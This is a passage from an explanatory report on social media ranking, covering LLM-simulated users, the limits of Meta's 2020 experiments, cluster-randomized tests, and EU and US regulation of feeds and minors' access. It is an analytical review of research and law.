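The fall in reactions also shows that a company can do much more than an experimenter with a few thousand volunteers. But Talaga and colleagues didn't measure anyone's opinions, so we can't tell from their study whether four years with far less news made Facebook's users less hostile to one another.

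### Platforms with simulated users

Nobody outside a company can rerun a platform for several years under a different ranking, so some researchers build small artificial platforms and simulate the users with language models. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, based 500 simulated users on real respondents' answers to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five widely reposted ones from accounts they didn't follow.

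In this simulation the follow network can change, which a short feed experiment hardly allows. A repost brings a writer new followers, who then see more of that writer's posts and may repost them. By the end, only about 8% of follow links crossed party lines, and the most-followed tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers than moderate ones.

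Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes, including a chronological feed and a feed that favoured posts scoring high for empathy and reasoning. The latter used the same family of Google classifiers as two of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested on real people. The inequality measure in the table runs from 0, when everyone has the same number of followers, to 1, when one person has them all.

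| | Original feed | Chronological | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of followers | 0.83 | 0.51 | Slightly higher than the original |
| Inequality of reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 | Slightly higher than the original |
| Follow links that cross party lines | 8% | No improvement | 13% |
| Link between partisanship and influence | Weak | Stronger | Much weaker |

The chronological feed stopped popular posts from becoming more popular just because more people saw them, and the most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203. But partisan users gained an advantage, possibly because their posts stood out more among ordinary ones. The bridging feed removed most of the partisans' advantage but concentrated attention on a narrow set of high-scoring posts. The other four changes, which included hiding follower counts and showing more posts from the other party, did little to reduce partisan sorting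 or the partisans' advantage.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems come from reposting and following and would arise even without a recommendation algorithm. Their original platform supports this only weakly, because it selected half of every feed by popularity. The chronological version supports it better, because its users sorted themselves by party just as much.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real tweets and tested ways to interest them in reliable news. News drew 1.1% of reactions in the unaltered feed, 7.6% after the researchers placed two news posts at random in each feed, and 40.8% when they were at or near the top. Much of the last increase comes from how the simulation works. A language model reads the whole feed at once as one text, and 70%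 of its reactions in the unaltered feed went to the first three posts, regardless of topic.

Li and colleagues compared their simulation with an experiment in which real people saw more news on YouTube. In the YouTube experiment, each extra percentage point of news in the feed raised news' share of viewing by 1.36 points. In the simulation, each extra point raised news' share of reactions by 1.33 or 1.11 points, depending on how many posts the researchers added. This match is weaker evidence for the simulation than it looks, because users who reacted to posts at random would produce a figure of 1. The simulated users also received random feeds that didn't depend on what others did, so the simulation can't show how effects spread from person to person.

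*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is another reason for caution about simulated people. The researchers gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then had it answer new questions as that person. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the model's answers and the participants' own was only 0.20. The model's accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% when it was given only demographic facts such as age and party, and 62.9% for random answers.

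The simulated people's average answer differed from the real people's by 0.35 SD, more than ten times the effect of the five rankers on polarization. Some of that error would cancel out when a simulation compares two feeds, because it would affect both. A worse problem for studying norms is that simulated people vary less than real ones. On real platforms, a small minority writes most political posts and reshares most of the false ones, and a simulation with too little variation will tend to leave those people out.

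Simulations are therefore most useful for identifying possible side effects, such as the concentration of attention under a bridging feed, before anyone tests a ranking on real people.

### What the 2020 null results can rule out

Meta's experiments during the 2020 election found no detectable change in affective polarization when people's feeds were unranked, had no reshares or showed less from their own side. Soon after the papers came out in 2023, the economist Tom Cunningham argued that many readers had concluded too much from these results. Each result was compatible with an effect of up to about 0.03 standard deviations, and he estimated that the effect of social media as a whole could be 10 to 20 times larger than the effects such experiments measure.

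His multiplier is based on several differences between the experiments and the real history of social media. By his estimate, the changes cut a participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15%, and they did not apply to the participant's friends and family. The surveys measured polarization an average of about six weeks into the three-month experiments. Facebook had also already reduced partisan material before the experiments began.

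Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 1.1 SD over 40 years. If it grew steadily, about 0.4 SD of that came between 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, and 2020. An effect of 0.03 SD multiplied by 10 to 20 is 0.3 to 0.6 SD. On these assumptions, the null results can't rule out that social media caused all the growth since 2006, or that it caused none, since the true effect could be zero. Cunningham calls the multiplier rough, and it includes guesses about spillovers that nobody has measured.

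He still doubts that social media is the main cause, for reasons that don't depend on the experiments. Polarization had been rising for decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries where social media is widely used show no consistent rise in polarization. American cable television and talk radio also carry a lot of partisan material.

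Spillovers weaken one of these points. If politicians learn on Facebook which attacks work and then repeat them on television, people who never go online will hear them too. But spillovers could not explain growth before social media, and the comparison of groups ends in 2012, six years before Facebook's change.

### Assigning whole groups

A company can measure how friends affect one another by giving connected people the same feed. *Monte Carlo Experiments of Network Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Trencséni, 2023) uses simulated networks to show why giving the altered feed to scattered users understates its effect. If the altered feed leads some users to post more, their friends in the comparison group see those posts and post more as well, so the gap between the groups shrinks.

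In the earlier illustration, if a random half of all users get the calmer feed, people in the comparison group also warm a little, so the difference between the groups is 1.5 points, although changing everyone's feed would give 2.1. If the company instead assigns feeds to clusters of friends, so that 80% of each person's friends have the same feed as that person, the measured difference rises to about 1.8.

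Companies already run such tests. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes one at Facebook that grouped people by their past interactions on Stories, short-lived posts that friends can reply to. The change being tested affected how viewers replied, and the grouped test detected effects on the people who posted the stories, which ordinary tests had missed. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, ran grouped and ungrouped tests side by side on 2% of its users because people in one condition share videos with people in the other. LinkedIn builds clusters around individual writers so that most of a writer's closest contacts get the same ranking, a method that *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) develops further. A researcher could use LinkedIn's method to test whether writers become kinder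 when a ranking rewards kindness.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that many null results in social media studies may come from assigning people to conditions individually. They say a proper test would put all of a person's friends and family on the platform in the same condition. They expect individual assignment usually to underestimate the size of effects, but say some studies could overstate them, for example if users would leave for a rival platform.

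Grouped tests need far more people because friends resemble each other, so each additional friend adds less information. If 1% of the variation in people's answers lies between clusters of 1,000 friends, a grouped test needs about 11 times as many people as an ordinary one. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD without a baseline survey would take roughly 190,000 people per experimental group instead of 17,400. A platform could manage that, but outside researchers would struggle to recruit so many.

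Experiments on clusters of friends also can't measure how a national politician would respond, because the politician's followers belong to thousands of clusters. To measure that, a company would have to change the feed for a whole country. Meta has already treated countries differently, for example by blocking news in Australia for a time in 2021 and in Canada from 2023. It could choose at random which countries get a new ranking first, and survey people in all of them before and after. But with ten countries in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects larger than about 1.25 times the usual spread between countries. Surveying the same countries repeatedly would make smaller effects detectable, but a single war or election could still outweigh the effect of the feed.

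## Who sets these levers, and under what rules?

On every large platform, employees set the levers, owners can overrule their decisions, and users pick from the options the company offers. For example, only Meta can choose which countries get a new Facebook ranking first. Governments have begun to limit these choices, most often to protect children.

### Staff, owners and users

Some of the fullest accounts of who decides come from a lawsuit in which Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, are challenging a California law on feeds for minors. Judge Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) summarizes the companies' descriptions of their ranking systems. All three first apply written rules that exclude or demote some posts, then rank the rest with models their engineers built. YouTube's vice-president of engineering said the company optimizes its system for long-term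 satisfaction. TikTok said its system looks for the videos each person would find most interesting and informative. The companies also stressed that people had chosen the goals, including maximizing engagement.

Employees also choose the weights, which can matter as much as the goal. In the earlier example of two posts on X, an insulting repost outranked a photo with a description. If X's engineers cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, the photo would rank higher, with a score of 0.067 to the repost's 0.048, for the same user and the same predicted reactions.

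A platform's owners can replace the people who run it as well as change its ranking weights. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls X. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture led by American and Emirati investors, with ByteDance, its Chinese parent, keeping just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. TikTok's American users, whom the company estimates at more than 170 million a month, had no vote on the change.

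Users control a few settings. X has a chronological tab, Meta lets people ask for more or less political content, and YouTube largely stops recommending videos on its home page to people who switch off and clear their viewing history. Most people keep the default, as about three-quarters of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X had done.

### What the companies have kept and dropped

Meta has rolled back the most limits on reach. It ended professional fact-checking in the United States and its demotion of political posts, and in January 2025 it announced that it would also drop most demotions of posts that its software only predicted would break the rules. Fact-checkers' ratings used to reduce a post's reach, but the user-written notes that replaced them don't, so a false post can now keep its place in the feed with a correction underneath.

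X dropped its retweet prompt and then, in November 2022, stopped enforcing its rules against false claims about Covid-19. Under its policy of "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", in place since April 2023, X can leave up a post that breaks its rule on hateful conduct but show it to fewer people. X has also said that authors can't earn advertising money from posts that get a Community Note. This is one of the few measures aimed directly at authors' incentives.

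In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 presidential election. It has relied mainly on demoting videos. In 2019 it began recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and it reported that Americans then spent 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to.

In 2021 TikTok adopted a more targeted prompt, labelling videos whose claims fact-checkers couldn't confirm and asking people who tried to share one whether they were sure. The company reported that sharing of these videos fell by 24% in its test. This was much larger than the 2.6% fall that Meta's accuracy advertisements produced, perhaps because TikTok's question appears on the doubtful video at the moment of sharing. But the prompt also slows the spread of unconfirmed claims that turn out to be true.

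### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied since 2023 to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms must state the main criteria they use to rank content. The largest must also offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will like). Every year they must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections, public debate and mental health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

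A feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular nearby or around the world, so it relies on how everyone has reacted instead of predicting how one person will react. A pile-on that draws thousands of comments could still reach the top. Companies can also make the option tiresome to use. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling.

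The DSA also changes who decides what researchers may see. During the 2020 election project, Meta could refuse outside academics' requests for data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator for internal data on risks to the public. This can include the results of tests a company has already run. The law doesn't let researchers change anybody's feed, so they can't use it to run experiments that the company hasn't run itself.

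The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties on the largest platforms. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for obstructing researchers' access to public data, using misleading verification badges and keeping a poor archive of advertisements. The fine did not concern X's ranking.

The Commission moved closer to regulating feed ranking in July 2026, when it reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram were addictive by design. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalized recommendations among the features at issue, along with infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, put Meta's maximum fine at about $12 billion.

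On 6 November, the European Commission went further in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, objecting that the more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok can still contest the evidence, but if the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

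Companies write their own risk assessments, and regulators then judge them. TikTok had identified some of these dangers itself, but the European Commission's investigators found that it hadn't analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the Commission made a similar complaint about scam advertisements, a risk it said had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. The act also covers harm to public debate, but the Commission's 2026 findings on recommendations concerned addiction and mental health.

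### Is ranking a form of speech?

In the United States, the Constitution's First Amendment limits how governments can regulate speech, and it protects companies as well as people. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted platforms' power to remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't properly examined all the ways each law might apply.

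Most of the justices also said that a platform expresses itself when it removes or demotes posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does by choosing articles. They left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". The digital-rights group EFF reads the decision as protecting a right to curate and recommend that governments can hardly restrict. The privacy group EPIC reads it more narrowly in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, arguing that governments may regulate even protected curation if they have a valid reason. Wanting to balance public debate, the reason Florida and Texas gave, is not a valid reason. The Florida case is still going. Techdirt reported that in June 2026 the judge declined to rule for either side without a trial.

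California's SB 976 raises the question that the Supreme Court left open. Without a parent's consent, platforms may not give an "addictive feed" to users they know are minors. The law defines that as a feed that selects or orders other users' posts using information about the user or the user's device, not counting posts from accounts the user has asked to see. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). The court treated whether a particular feed is expressive as a question that depends heavily on the facts, so Meta, TikTok and Google sued separately with details of their own systems.

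Davila ruled against the companies on 5 August 2026. He accepted that banning hate speech from a platform conveys a moral judgement. But he reasoned that a company shows somebody a run of cat videos because an algorithm predicts they will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. The feed, in his view, "is merely a mirror" of the user's apparent interests. The companies argued that people chose the algorithm's goals, but Davila held that choosing to maximize engagement isn't a message either.

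Calling a feed a mirror of its users is a poor description of what it does, whatever the merits of that description in law. A platform can reorder a user's feed by changing the weight it gives to replies, even if the user's behaviour stays the same. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's users didn't want more of the political posts its algorithm picked for them. Yet this evidence doesn't help the companies much, because they told the court that their feeds convey something like "we think you'll find this interesting", and a choice of weights can steer people without expressing any opinion.

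By Davila's reasoning, a ranker that raises compassionate posts for everyone looks more like protected speech than engagement ranking does, because it applies the company's own standard to what people write. American legislators might therefore be able to restrict engagement ranking for minors but not to order a company to promote compassionate posts.

The companies have appealed, and later in August Davila refused to suspend the law for them during the appeal, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported. Law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, told the appeals court that deciding which messages fit together is itself protected, according to their brief as quoted in MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026). Writing for EFF, Mackey (2026) argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*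 that teenagers have their own right to receive what other people say, and that recommendations help them find it. California filed its reply in October, and the appeals court had not announced a decision by the end of that month.

### Other state laws for minors

New York has a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act of 2024. Vielkind (2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*) reports that the final rules restrict feeds that are based on a child's earlier likes and engagement, and ban notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. Platforms will have to check users' ages. The rules take effect on 25 January 2027 (Kalau, 2026, *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*).

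Courts have split over laws that restrict minors' access more broadly. A federal appeals court sided with Ohio in June 2026, a ruling that Techdirt criticized as a product of moral panic. In October another appeals court found that Florida could probably bar children under 14 from platforms with "addictive features" (MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026)). In February a judge in Virginia ruled against a one-hour daily limit for under-16s because it restricted both too much and too little, and the case went to appeal.

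Two other laws regulate the levers more directly. An Arkansas law would forbid algorithms and design features that could "cause" a user to develop an eating disorder, buy drugs or become addicted to social media (MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court*, 2026). An engineer would find it hard to know in advance whether a given ranking weight breaks that rule. Minnesota requires a mental-health warning at login, which adds friction. NetChoice is challenging both laws and says the warning turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state (Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*).

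### How well the rules fit the evidence

Legislators had aims other than changing norms, so a rule can be reasonable without support from experiments on norms. But people often defend these rules as a cure for hostility or extremism, and the experimental support for that claim varies a great deal.

| Rule | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| EU: offer a feed without profiling | Switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on people's politics. The case for this rule is that people should have a choice. |
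| EU: reduce risks to public debate | Demoting hostile posts on X warmed feelings towards the other party slightly, so companies have at least one measure that works a little. |
| EU: give researchers data | Meta's 63 emergency changes during the 2020 experiments show how much outsiders can miss without it. |
| California and New York: no personalized feeds for minors without a parent's consent | The big ranking experiments enrolled adults and mostly measured political attitudes. They say little about children's sleep or mental health. |
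| Minnesota: a warning at login | Reminders at the entrance to an imitation feed didn't reduce engagement with harmful posts. |

California also wanted platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Some evidence supports this, since people who get more likes for outraged posts later express more outrage. But it was the only provision that the appeals court thought was probably unconstitutional.

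California's definition is poorly suited to the problem of hostile norms. It covers feeds that use information about the viewer, so a platform could legally rank posts for every teenager by total replies, and pile-ons would outrank milder posts much as they do now. But a ranker that favoured kind posts and learned what each child liked to read would need a parent's permission.

### Who decides what counts as prosocial?

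China's government decides which values recommendation algorithms should favor. Its rules on these algorithms, in force since March 2022, direct companies to promote "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", especially in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics. Officials are unlikely to count criticism of themselves as positive. Companies whose algorithms could shape public opinion must register them with the authorities. Like the DSA, the rules also let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics.

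Critics of prosocial ranking fear a private version of this, in which a few engineers and academics decide which opinions sound constructive. When Zuckerberg ended fact-checking in 2025, he said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". A rule that doesn't mention politics can still affect one side more. Twitter's retweet prompt, for example, reduced sharing of liberal outlets more than sharing of conservative ones. Stray and colleagues also relied on their own judgement when deciding which classifiers to keep.

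Defenders of prosocial ranking reply that every ranking steers people, so refusing to choose a goal only leaves the existing one in place. The evidence supports this, since X's ranked feed moved people's views on current issues to the right even though X presented it simply as a feed "for you". But this doesn't show that a prosocial ranker would steer people less, or more fairly. Researchers could check by measuring whether it moves opinions on taxes, immigration or abortion towards one party. Such a shift would be hard to justify by calling the posts "constructive".

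Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argued in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021) that democracies need conflict and that platforms should try to make it more constructive. Whether a ranker does that depends on how it scores posts. The Diverse Approval ranker showed only posts that a model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. In 1961, Gallup found that 61% of Americans disapproved of the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A rule like Diverse Approval's would probably have excluded their posts, however polite. A ranker that scores tone would have given their posts a better chance, unless they sounded outraged.

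Surveys suggest that people disagree less than the dispute implies. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Steve Rathje and colleagues asked 511 Americans what spreads on social media and what should. Most thought that divisive posts, outrage and misinformation go viral but shouldn't, and that accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but don't. Their answers depended only weakly on their politics.

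This gives a company some licence to demote hostility, but less than it seems to. Republicans and Democrats can both oppose "misinformation" while disagreeing about which posts contain it. People's choices about particular posts also differ from their general principles. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from posts people said they wanted, those feeds still contained many attacks on the other side.

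### Letting users choose

If people disagree about what a feed should promote, a platform could let each of them choose. Bluesky comes closest to this, since anyone can build a feed there and anyone else can subscribe to it. Dorian Quelle and Alexandre Bovet studied its first 5 million users in *Bluesky: Network Topology, Polarization, and Algorithmic Curation* (2025) and found that people had created many feeds but few users had adopted them. Bluesky's users shared mostly centre-left news, yet they split into two clear camps over Israel and the Palestinians. The study can't show whether the choice of feeds affected this split, but it evidently didn't prevent it.

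Letting users choose their feed also does little to change what other people post. Someone who picks a calm feed may still get replies from people who picked an angry one, and a politician will go on writing for whichever feed has the larger audience. Norms depend on what a whole group sees, so each user's choice affects people who had no part in it.

Which feed is the default therefore matters more than which feeds are available. Suppose X offered a calmer feed that narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 degrees, as the rankers in Stray's experiment did, and 24% of users chose the non-default feed, as in the X experiment. The average gap across all users would narrow by 0.36 degrees if the calmer feed were optional, and by 1.14 degrees if it were the default, which users could still opt out of. The 0.36 figure is probably too high, because people who seek out a calmer feed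 are likely to be calmer already.
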